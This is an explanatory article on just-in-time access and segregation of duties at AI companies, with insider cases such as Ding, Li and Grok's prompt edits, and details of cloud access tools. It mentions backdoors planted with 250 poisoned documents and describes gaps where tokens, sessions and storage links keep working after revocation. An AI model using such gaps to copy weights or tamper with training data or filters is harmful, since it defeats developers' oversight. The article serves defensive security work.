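# Just-in-time access and segregation of duties for sensitive AI systems

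## What are standing privileges and conflicting roles, and why do they matter for AI systems?

Just-in-time access and segregation of duties are two rules for controlling the most powerful permissions in a computer system. Under just-in-time access, a person requests a powerful permission when a task needs it, and the system automatically removes the permission after a set time. Segregation of duties, also called separation of duties, divides a sensitive process among several people so that no one can complete it alone. Both rules originated outside artificial intelligence, but AI companies have strong reasons to use them, because a thief who copies one set of files can run a company's best model, and an employee who changes a few other files can alter how that model behaves for everyone who uses it.

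Just-in-time access and segregation of duties each correct a common fault in how organisations grant access. Just-in-time access addresses standing privileges, which are powerful permissions that an account holds even when no one is using them. Segregation of duties addresses conflicting roles, which are sets of permissions that are acceptable separately but dangerous when one person or account holds both.

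### Origins in accounting and early computing

Accountants have long required two people for any step at which one person could both steal money and hide the theft, a practice often called dual control. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a payroll example in which the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one.

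In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One was least privilege, which means that every user and program should have only the permissions its work requires. Another was separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys to open a lock instead of one. They argued that this is more robust because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident or betrayal is enough to open the lock. They credited Roger Needham with seeing in 1973 that this applied to computers, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing examples. They thought the principles worked best as warnings that a design that violates one should be reviewed carefully.

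Least privilege limits which permissions an account has, and just-in-time access extends it by also limiting when the account has them. Segregation of duties applies the two-key idea to a whole process. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, and they valued such rules because they let a person judge whether the need is real.

### Identity, permission and role

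Authentication means checking that people are who they claim to be, and authorisation means granting them access to something. An engineer who logs in with a password and a hardware key has authenticated, but she may still not be allowed to open a particular folder. Just-in-time access and segregation of duties both concern authorisation. A company with an excellent login system can still let several hundred employees copy its most valuable files, and a better login won't stop an employee from misusing access the company gave them.

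Companies usually grant permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions for people or accounts that do the same job, such as "training engineer" or "support analyst". Provisioning is the process of granting, changing and removing an account's roles and permissions. It tends to leave people with too much access, because they complain about missing permissions but seldom notice extra ones. An engineer who moves between three teams, for example, may end up with the roles of all three. The *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), a guide for federal agencies from the US General Services Administration, warns that unused but active permissions create risk, and traces many of them to former employees, default accounts and abandoned accounts. It advises agencies to review privileged access at least every 30 days and to remove it within 24 hours of the need ending.

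Privileged access is permission to read, copy or change sensitive assets, or to change who may do so. Some official definitions are narrower. NIST defines a *privileged user* as someone with authority to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users cannot. An AI researcher who can read a model's files but has no administrative role might fall outside that definition, though she could do more damage with her account than many administrators could with theirs. GSA's list of typical characteristics fits AI companies better because it includes any access that affects the confidentiality or integrity of an application. GSA also counts accounts used by software, known as machine identities, which include the accounts AI agents act through.

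### A permission that never expires

Suppose an engineer looks after the storage that holds a company's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Twice a month she copies a set of weights to a test machine, which takes about two hours, but her account can read the storage all year.

She uses the permission for 48 of the 8,760 hours in a year, less than 1 per cent, but anyone who controls her account can copy the weights at any time. Under just-in-time access, she would hold the permission only for those 48 hours. For the rest of the year she would have only eligibility, the right to request it.

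That arithmetic somewhat overstates the rule's benefit. An intruder in the engineer's account could wait for her next session, or file a request that looks just like her usual one. The benefit therefore depends on the checks between the request and the grant, such as a colleague who must approve it or an alert that reaches the engineer by another route. If the system grants every request immediately, eligibility is little more than a standing privilege with an extra click, although the click does leave a record. People also keep whatever they copied before their permission expired.

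### Powers that should not meet in one account

Suppose one person at an AI company can edit the safety filter, the software that blocks harmful requests to a model or harmful answers from it, and can also approve the edit and deploy it to the public. Each of those powers is an ordinary part of somebody's job, but together they let that person exempt a friend's account from the filter, or switch off a whole category of protection, before any colleague has looked at the change.

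The most valuable split is between editing and approving. It produces second-party approval, a rule that someone other than the requester must authorise an action before it happens. Having another person or an automatic process handle deployment also prevents an editor from getting approval for one version and releasing another. OWASP's *Separation of duties*, a page from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, adds a rule of thumb that whoever monitors an action should be separate from both the approver and the person who carries it out. Otherwise, a wrongdoer could also hide what they did. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, similarly recommends that staff who administer access should not also administer audits.

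Organisations can enforce such splits in advance, by barring anyone from holding both roles, or at the moment of use, by requiring a different person for the second step. Computer scientists have built formal models of both methods. In practice, conflicting roles can be hard to spot because the filter's code may be in one system, the approvals in another and the deployment tool in a third, and an administrator who looks at only one will find nothing wrong. For this reason, NIST tells organisations to consider all their systems together.

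Just-in-time access limits how long someone holds a permission, while segregation of duties limits which permissions one person can combine. The two examples show why neither rule can replace the other. If the filter's editor could request permission to edit, approve and deploy for a single hour, just-in-time access would shorten the danger but not remove it, because an hour is enough time to do all three. The weight engineer has no conflicting roles, since reading the storage takes only one permission. A company that checked only for conflicting roles would let her keep that permission all year.

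### What an AI organisation has to protect

Most of the harms are of three kinds. Theft is taking a copy to use or sell. Tampering is making an unauthorised change, usually in secret. Snooping is reading private material without a legitimate reason, even if the material goes no further. The table gives the main harm for each asset, though many are vulnerable to more than one.

| Asset | Main harm | What the harm looks like |
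|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft | Someone runs the model outside the company, without its safeguards |
| Training data | Tampering | Planted examples teach the model a hidden behaviour |
| Users' conversations | Snooping | An employee reads a stranger's private messages |
| Research code and techniques | Theft | A rival reproduces years of work |
| Safety filters and system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model) | Tampering | An edit removes a protection for some or all users |
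| Evaluation graders (programs or models that score answers in tests) | Tampering | An unsafe model passes its tests |
| Logs | Tampering | Someone erases the evidence of a misuse |
| The access system | Tampering | Someone grants their own account any of the powers above |

Theft and snooping require only read access, while tampering requires write access. A company that watches for large downloads may therefore miss a small, damaging edit. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that tampering has received too little attention, since RAND, a US research organisation, has published a detailed framework for preventing the theft of weights but no equivalent exists for tampering.

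Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen weight file gives the thief a working capability straight away. The thief can run the model or train it further without paying for the research behind it. Access to weights is also fairly easy to restrict, because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues addressed the protection of weights in the earlier RAND framework, which grades defences in five security levels.

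Research techniques are harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen technique can therefore improve every model the thief later builds, provided the thief has the computers and engineers to use it. Techniques are recorded in documents and chat messages as well as in code, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. Access rules can reduce the number of people who learn a technique, and the same researchers say that wider internal access generally means a higher risk of a leak. But anyone who has learned a technique still knows it after their access expires.

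An attacker can compromise a model by changing very little of its training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a finding by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off. The same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so a larger training set did not require more malicious documents. An insider with write access could add 250 files in minutes, so a time limit on that access gives little protection. Having a second person review what goes into the data gives more, if the reviewer can recognise a poisoned document at all. Training runs need similar protection, and one of the measures in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* uses roles to restrict who may start or modify a run.

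Inventories of AI assets do not always include logs and access systems, the last rows of the table. The Atlantic Council (2025), a US think tank, divides the data in the AI supply chain into seven components, including training data, testing data and weights. It does not list logs or access systems, which is reasonable for a study of data, but both belong near the top of an inventory for access control. Companies use logs to detect misuse of all their other assets, and RAND recommends storing them where nobody can alter them later.

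The access system deserves the strictest controls. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access file X. Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara can open the file today, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on up the chain. An employee who has no access to the weights but controls roles can quickly grant themselves access. GSA tells agencies to start with systems that can change access controls, which it calls the most significant concern.

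### Insiders, intruders and mistakes

Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer was that the "intruder" may be one of its legitimate users. NIST's guidance on logging lists three sources of misuse: authorised users acting deliberately, authorised users acting by accident, and outsiders who have taken over an account. GSA groups accident and malice together under "insider threat". They are better kept separate, because fear of discovery may deter a malicious user but has no effect on someone who does not know they are doing anything wrong.

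A malicious insider is someone, such as an employee or contractor, who sets out to misuse legitimate access. Insiders pass every identity check and often know where the valuable files are. Just-in-time access requires them to state a purpose and leave a record before each use, which may deter some and will help investigators with others. Segregation of duties forces an insider to recruit an accomplice, but neither rule stops two colleagues who are both willing to misuse their access.

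An outsider using an insider's account has usually obtained it by deception, for example with a phishing message that tricks an employee into revealing a password. According to GSA, most attacks start with a low-level account, which the attacker uses to look for a forgotten privileged account and gain more access. Standing privileges are what this attacker hopes to find. Segregation of duties forces the attacker to take over a second account as well, which is harder but perhaps not twice as hard. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, foreign agents phish the staff of an AI company and steal the credentials of several engineers on the same team. If those engineers could approve one another's requests, the agents could make a request from one stolen account and approve it from another.

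Just-in-time access and segregation of duties also work well against honest mistakes, which get less attention. One of GSA's examples is a user who accidentally deletes all of an organisation's data with a single command. If the user's account has no power to delete at that moment, the command fails. A second person may also catch an error that the first no longer notices, and the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* standard lists fewer errors and less fraud among the benefits of dividing work. The first benefit Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for least privilege was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors.

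## What have insiders and intruders done with access at AI companies?

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files for almost a year, has the fullest public record of any insider case because it went to trial. Most other cases rest on a company's own statement or on a complaint that no court has tested. They still give some idea of whether the harm would have been smaller if the person's access had expired automatically, or if the work had needed a second person.

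### Engineers who copied files they could already read

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI models, run efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job authorised him to read confidential information about those data centres, including their hardware, the software that manages them and the models they support. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. He copied the contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which prosecutors said helped him escape immediate detection.

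Google took ordinary care to protect its network. According to the indictment, it logged certain transfers out of the network, required two-factor logins for every employee, and had an alert for when someone's door badge and network connection were in different places. Ding got around the badge check by having a colleague scan Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. In December 2023, Google noticed new uploads to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for another three weeks.

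On about 29 December 2023, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found records of his earlier uploads, the oldest from 19 months before. By then he had also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

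A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft will do so. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and in an earlier order Chhabria called the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up "overwhelming" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison, but Ding received one day less than a year, along with two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and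 a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Automatic expiry probably would not have stopped Ding. He was an engineer reading documents about the systems he worked on, and any sensible rule would have let him keep renewing his access. But expiry might have left a more useful record. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that a prosecutor told the jury in closing arguments that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. If he had needed to state a purpose each time he requested access, Google would have had a series of requests to compare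 with his projects. Someone would still have had to make that comparison, and nobody was comparing the upload logs with anything.

Segregation of duties would have done even less, since reading a document takes only one person. Google could have required a second person to approve transfers out of its network, but a check for confidential files might well have missed text Ding had pasted into a notes application and saved in another format.

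Ding worked on software for GPUs, but at least three of the seven categories of secrets in the indictment concern TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself. He may have needed those documents too, because his authorisation covered the data centres as a whole. If he did not, least privilege alone would have kept much of the material from him, without time limits or a second approver.

The prosecution and defense disagreed about how many people could read the documents. The indictment alleges that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The guilty verdict means the jury thought Google took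 reasonable measures to keep the documents secret. The jury could have reached it without rejecting the lawyers' number, because a company can satisfy trade secret law while giving far more people access to its files than need it for their work.

Xuechen Li's case resembles Ding's but happened much faster. Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential material from his company laptop to storage he controlled. By the time he resigned three days later, he had accepted a job at OpenAI. He left xAI on 1 August. xAI found the transfer on 11 August, 17 days after the copying, in a routine review of logs from software that guards against data theft.

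These are allegations, although strong ones. xAI says that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted in writing that he took the files, and also admitted deleting logs and renaming and compressing files to hide it. At a hearing in September 2025, the company accused him of taking its "entire code base", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). His lawyer warned that complying with a court order could incriminate him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. The judge found enough evidence for that temporary order but did not rule on whether he was liable.

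xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the same judge dismissed the suit for a second time in June 2026, without permission to amend it, because asking a new hire about past work is not encouragement to steal. The dismissal says little about what Li himself did.

In the complaint, xAI says it gave Li "restricted and controlled" access for his job, but also that he had access to, and responsibility for, components across all of the company's technology. These statements may both be true, since early employees of a small company often work on everything and tend to keep their permissions as it grows. xAI had grown beyond 20 engineers by July 2025. An access review based on which components Li had used in the past month might have reduced what he could take.

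Automatic expiry could have had a similar effect, but only on code that he did not already have on his laptop. Engineers normally keep working copies of the code they edit, and those copies remain when a server permission expires. Closing his account promptly when he resigned would not have helped either. If the complaint is right, he finished copying three days before xAI knew he was leaving. Ding also made his uploads before he resigned. Removing leavers' access quickly is a good rule, but it only addresses people who come back to take something.

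Segregation of duties again offers nothing, because copying from one's own laptop is not a process with a second step.

The cases follow a similar pattern, but the methods of copying vary. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's post *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI alleges that a second engineer took code for xAI's computing infrastructure using AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer between nearby devices. A log on a remote server would not necessarily record such a transfer. Suppliers to AI companies have the same problem. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) describes a dispute between two firms that label data for AI developers. A judge ordered one firm not to use or destroy information it allegedly got from the other while interviewing and then hiring one of that firm's employees.

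### Changes to training runs and to Grok's instructions

In two other sets of cases, someone allegedly altered a working system rather than copying from it. Segregation of duties is more useful against this kind of misuse.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the interference affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. The following month Chinese media reported that it was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company's account is an accusation, and it omits the details most relevant to access control, such as which permissions the intern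 held and how long the interference went on.

An intern on a research team presumably needed to run training jobs, and may well have needed to do so every day, so a time limit on access would have changed little. If the intern could alter code or files that other people's jobs depended on, requiring a colleague to approve changes to shared training code would have stopped the intern from changing that code alone. RAND's recommendation to use roles to restrict who may modify a training run addresses the same weakness. Neither measure would help if the intern could reach the running jobs directly, or if the reviewer could not tell sabotage from a careless mistake. Machine-learning experiments also often fail for innocent reasons, which makes sabotage harder to notice.

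Grok's system prompt is a clearer case because xAI explained what went wrong. In February 2025, users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, in violation of its policies.

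Users of X discovered the first change within days and the second within hours. This was partly luck, because Grok's odd answers appeared in public replies and were absurd enough to attract attention. An edit that made the model slightly more favourable to one company's products might have lasted much longer.

By May, xAI had a policy of segregating these duties. The company said that the change had circumvented an existing code review process for prompts, and it promised further checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. The February incident had already exposed this risk. An employee could still get around the review, which suggests that the system that published the prompt did not block unreviewed changes. Segregation of duties would have prevented the harm if software had enforced it, but xAI relied on people to follow the policy.

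Just-in-time access is a weaker remedy for prompt edits, because an edit takes seconds and even a short access window leaves time to make one. A request for editing rights at three in the morning might have looked suspicious, but only if someone was awake to review it. xAI also promised to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, which limits how long the damage lasts but doesn't prevent it.

### A storage link and an internal forum

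The strongest case for automatic expiry is an accidental exposure rather than a theft. In September 2023 Wiz, a cloud security company, described a storage link that AI researchers at Microsoft had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for downloading their open-source models. The link was meant to give access only to the models, but it opened the whole storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also gave full control instead of read-only access, so a stranger could have replaced the models with versions containing malicious code, which others could then have downloaded. Microsoft said that the link exposed no customer data.

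Microsoft's researchers first published the link in July 2020 with an expiry date of October 2021. In October 2021, they renewed it until October 2051. Wiz found the link and told Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later.

If the link's first expiry date had been kept, the data would have been open for about 15 months instead of 35. A limit of a week or a month would have shortened that further, but a short limit doesn't suit a link that people need for downloading public models, which may be why someone chose 30 years. Expiry works only if the person who wants the access cannot set the date as far ahead as they like. Requiring a second person to approve the link would have had a fair chance of preventing the exposure entirely. The link's scope was too broad, and a reviewer who opened it would have seen folders that should not have been shared, though one who checked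 only that the link worked would have approved it.

Wiz also pointed out that links of this type leave no central record when someone creates them. An administrator at Microsoft therefore could not have listed them all to find the ones with absurd expiry dates, or enforced an expiry rule on links nobody knew existed.

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reportedly because no customer or partner information had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has not published how the hacker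 got in or how long the access lasted.

Neither just-in-time access nor segregation of duties would have helped much. Employees read an internal forum all day, so their access to it would never lapse for long, and reading a post doesn't need a colleague's approval. Smaller forums, each open only to the people on a project, would have limited what an intruder could read with one stolen login. But they would also have limited what OpenAI's researchers could learn from one another, and research companies have usually been reluctant to accept that tradeoff.

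### Where the rules would have made a difference

The table gives a judgement on each case. The answers in the last two columns are estimates, and those for ByteDance and OpenAI are based on very little detail.

| Case | Standing of the facts | Did the job need the access? | Would automatic expiry have helped? | Would splitting the work have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of trade secret theft; appeal pending | Mostly, though perhaps not for all the chip designs | Little; a better trail of requests | No |
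| Li, xAI | Allegations and a reported admission; temporary order only | In part; access covered the whole technology | A little, for code not already on the laptop | No |
| Intern, ByteDance | Company's accusation | Probably, to run experiments | No | Perhaps, for shared code |
| Grok's prompt, xAI | Company's own account | Unknown | Little | Yes, if software had enforced it |
| Storage link, Microsoft | Wiz's findings; Microsoft acknowledged the exposure | A narrow link, yes; this one, no | Yes, it would have shortened the exposure | Probably, if a reviewer had checked the scope |
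| Internal forum, OpenAI | Press report | Yes, for the employees | No | No |

Segregation of duties might have helped in the cases where someone changed or published something, but not where someone only read and copied. The cases that have reached the courts are mainly about copying. Automatic expiry would clearly have helped in only one case, where the access remained after people had stopped paying attention to it. It does little against an employee who is using a permission for real work that week, because the employee still needs most of that access.

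These six cases support just-in-time access and segregation of duties less than advocates of either rule might like, partly because of the assets involved. Ding and Li dealt with design documents and source code, which engineers use constantly. None of the cases involves a confirmed theft of a leading company's secret model weights. Just-in-time access looks most promising for weights because few people need to copy them, and only rarely, like the engineer who makes two copies a month. If it prevented a theft of weights, that success would not appear in a list of incidents like this one.

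In the copying cases, the speed of detection may have mattered as much as the permissions. Through a log review, xAI took 17 days to find a transfer that Li had allegedly tried to disguise. Google took 19 months to detect the copying in its case and needed a tip from outside its logs. xAI was too late to stop the files from leaving, but it got a court order before Li could spend much time at a competitor.

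### Thefts that nobody found or reported

The cases above are only the ones that somebody discovered. Ding might have gone unnoticed for longer if he had not tried to raise money at a conference, and a thief working for an intelligence service would have no reason to do that. The known insiders had a visible motive, a new company or a new job, and left within months of taking the files. An employee who stays for years and occasionally passes on a document would be far harder to spot. We cannot estimate from these cases how many such employees there are.

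Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its intrusion for more than a year, until a newspaper reported it. xAI explained the changes to Grok's prompt after thousands of users had seen the results. ByteDance commented on its incident when rumours were already circulating. If a company finds a similar problem before outsiders do, it can fix the problem without disclosing it, and often has no legal duty to do more.

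Court papers are more detailed, but each side writes them to win. The law that xAI relied on protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that sues therefore has an incentive to describe its access controls as strict, and xAI's complaint lists background checks, staff training, a NIST security standard and an outside audit. The defendant has an incentive to portray the controls as weak, as the argument over Google's 160,000 readers showed. Neither side has much interest in establishing who could open which file on which day, so the papers seldom include that information.

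The list is also biased against just-in-time access and segregation of duties, because it includes only cases where access controls failed or were missing. If an engineer asked for model weights but gave up after a colleague questioned the request, the attempt would not appear in any indictment.

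## How does just-in-time access work?

Under just-in-time access, the engineer who copies model weights to a test machine would need a new grant for each copy. AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft and Google each offer a tool for these grants, and the steps are nearly the same in all three.

### One request from start to finish

Before the engineer requests access, an administrator sets who may request which role and the longest time a grant can last. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* calls this rule an "entitlement," which also specifies whether requesters must give a reason or get approval. The engineer is now eligible to read the weights, but she cannot yet open the storage.

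When she needs to make a copy, she files a request. AWS's *TEAM Walkthrough* describes the request form in TEAM, a tool for temporary access to Amazon's cloud. She picks one account and one set of permissions, then enters a start time, a duration, a business reason and a ticket number for the work. Google's tool also lets her narrow the request, so she could ask for one model even if she is eligible for several.

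The ticket number is probably more useful than the written reason. Anyone can type "copying weights for testing", but a thief would find it harder to produce an open ticket that somebody else created. Software can also check tickets automatically, as Google suggests.

The system then runs the checks that need no human judgement, such as whether she is eligible and whether the duration is within the limit. Microsoft also lets administrators require a fresh login with a second factor, in case someone else is at her keyboard or has stolen her password.

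If the company requires approval, a person must then approve the request. Otherwise, Microsoft's tool activates the role immediately. Google's tool allows up to two rounds of approval, with as many as five approvals in each, and a request lapses if nobody answers within 24 hours. Practical 365's *Don’t Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight*, a trade article, argues that required approval could stop attackers who have already taken over an administrator's credentials. Without it, they can activate the role themselves once they pass the login check. Even when approval is required, a colleague may approve an attacker's request without reading it closely.

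At the start time, TEAM temporarily links the engineer's identity, the account and the permissions. She can then open a session, and AWS issues her a temporary credential, which is data that her computer sends with each command to prove it has permission. The grant determines when she may open sessions, but how long each credential works depends on the session length, which an administrator sets elsewhere.

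AWS logs what she does under her own identifier, and an auditor can follow the log in near real time. The walkthrough mentions only actions in the "control plane", the part of the cloud that manages settings and resources. Reading a stored file is a different type of action, so a company that wants to know who copied its weights must make sure it logs file reads too.

The grant ends when its time runs out, or earlier if the engineer or an approver ends it. TEAM then deletes the temporary link. Her access should end at expiry, but she can still reach the storage until the removal takes effect. This delay is sometimes much longer than administrators expect.

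Finally, someone reviews the log and compares what she did with what she asked to do. If she requested access to one model and read four, the reviewer should ask her why. The company also needs to keep its logs for a long time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarised a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported some intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days cannot trace such an intrusion to its start. Google needed records much older than 90 days to trace Linwei Ding's uploads.

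### Four ways to grant the permission

The main designs differ in what the system changes when it makes a grant, and in what the engineer then holds.

In Microsoft's usual design, the engineer has a dormant role and activates it. An activated role gives her the same access as a permanent one, but for a limited time. If the role lets her read every model the company owns, she can read them all for those two hours, so the role's scope needs separate attention. According to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC*, the standard access page in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, lets administrators make someone eligible for a role over a group of resources but not over a single one. Administrators who use that page would do well to keep the weights in a group that contains nothing else. Google's tool and TEAM instead add a role at the start and delete it at the end, but the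 engineer would hardly notice the difference.

With temporary group membership, the company gives the role to a normally empty group instead of to the engineer, and the tool adds her to that group for an hour or two. One group can carry permissions in several systems, which helps companies that use more than one cloud. AWS describes an arrangement in which Microsoft's tool controls the group and Amazon's cloud grants access to whoever is in it. The two systems have to synchronise their lists, which usually takes 2 to 10 minutes but can take 40 at busy times. This delay makes the engineer wait for access and then lets her keep it after her time in the group ends.

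A short-lived certificate or token includes its own expiry time. The access system signs it, and the storage checks the signature and the time without contacting the access system. For example, Teleport, a commercial product, can issue an engineer a certificate for one database that is valid for a fixed period, according to NHIMG, a website about machine identities. Nobody has to remove the access afterwards, and the certificate expires even if the access system has crashed. But cancelling a certificate early is difficult, because the storage doesn't check whether the access system has revoked it. AWS's temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. The default would leave a credential valid long after a two-hour job had finished.

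A broker is a program that holds the credential and uses it on the engineer's behalf. In a weaker version, it opens a session that is already logged in, so she can type commands but never sees the credential. AWS's *Temporary Elevated Access Management*, a self-assessment guide, prompts companies to check whether their tool hides the credential or shows users a long-lived one. In a stronger version, the engineer has no session. She asks for model A to be copied to test machine B, and the broker makes only that copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a related method for research techniques, in which build systems assemble the sensitive parts only while a job is running, then delete the result or restrict access to it.

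For model weights, the stronger kind of broker looks like the best of these designs, because engineers need to move the files but not read them. It suits repetitive tasks but not debugging, where an engineer cannot know in advance which commands she will need. The broker also has standing access to all the weights, so anyone who takes control of it gains all the access that the company removed from its engineers. That risk is usually still worth accepting, because one program with a few functions is easier to guard than dozens of people's accounts.

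### Access that continues after the grant ends

None of the three providers always removes access instantly. The delays in the table come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer's question (Sumarigo-MSFT, 2024), Microsoft's documentation on cancelling tokens, and the AWS arrangement with temporary groups.

| Source | What changes | Time until access stops |
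|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | An administrator or tool edits an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud | Someone leaves a group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| Sumarigo-MSFT | Someone loses a role in Azure | Up to 10 minutes |
| Microsoft | Someone leaves a group that has access to email or shared documents | Up to one day |
| AWS | A grant ends while a session is open | When the session ends, up to 12 hours later |

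Google adds that removing someone from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding them, which weakens security because people can keep access after they are removed. Its just-in-time tool edits policies directly, so it has the shorter delay of policy changes.

Delays can also add up and extend access beyond the intended time. In one example from AWS, an engineer activates a group membership for one hour. Her removal from the group may take up to another hour to reach Amazon's cloud. If she opens a one-hour session just before the removal takes effect, she can have access for up to three hours. AWS corrected its published account of these windows in June 2025, so other administrators could easily get them wrong too.

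A token can keep working even after an administrator disables its account. Microsoft's access tokens last about an hour by default, and most of its services rely on the information in the token. An attacker who already has a token may be able to use it for up to 90 minutes after the account is disabled, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a blog post from the security company ERNW.

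Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which its identity service alerts other services when, for example, someone disables an account or resets a password. ERNW checked tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found that only 33 supported it. It saw no sign of support in Azure Storage, where a company on Microsoft's cloud might well keep its model weights, or in Azure Key Vault, which stores keys and passwords. Microsoft's list of events that trigger an alert also doesn't include removing a role, so the ordinary expiry of a role may send no alert, though ERNW did not test this.

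One drawback of fast cancellation is that, where a service supports it, Microsoft may issue tokens that last up to 28 hours, on the theory that expiry then matters less. In ERNW's tests, only 7 of the 33 resources supported fast cancellation. Microsoft says it tried shorter tokens first and found that they made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk, which suggests that even a five-minute limit would not be a complete solution.

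If an account is stolen, it makes sense for an administrator to remove its role first and then disable it. Removing the role will probably cut off access to the weights within about ten minutes, while disabling the account could leave a stolen token working for well over an hour. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* notes that Azure Storage keeps a temporary copy of role assignments, so a role change may not take effect immediately.

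Stopping a live session in Amazon's cloud takes more work. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* has the administrator add the user to a rule that denies everything, remove the user's permissions, delete their open sessions and disable their account. The company must write the denial rule in advance. The administrator must then leave it in place for at least 12 hours, because the old credential may still be valid and removing the rule sooner could let an intruder's session work again.

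Storage links are even harder to withdraw. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* describes a "critical weakness" in the type of link that exposed 38 terabytes of the company's data. To cancel such a link, a company has to replace the key to the whole storage account, which breaks every application that uses that key. Microsoft now offers a policy, stored on the server, that lets an administrator cancel a link immediately, but it doesn't work for links that cover a whole account, as the link that exposed Microsoft's data did.

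AWS's equivalent, the presigned URL, has stricter limits. *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* gives a maximum life of seven days, so nobody could set an expiry date in 2051. The link also fails if the person who created it loses the necessary permission, according to AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs*. But AWS checks the expiry time only when a download starts, so a thief who starts downloading a large file one minute before the link expires can continue until the download finishes or the connection drops. Model weights are very large files, so this exception matters more for them than for most data.

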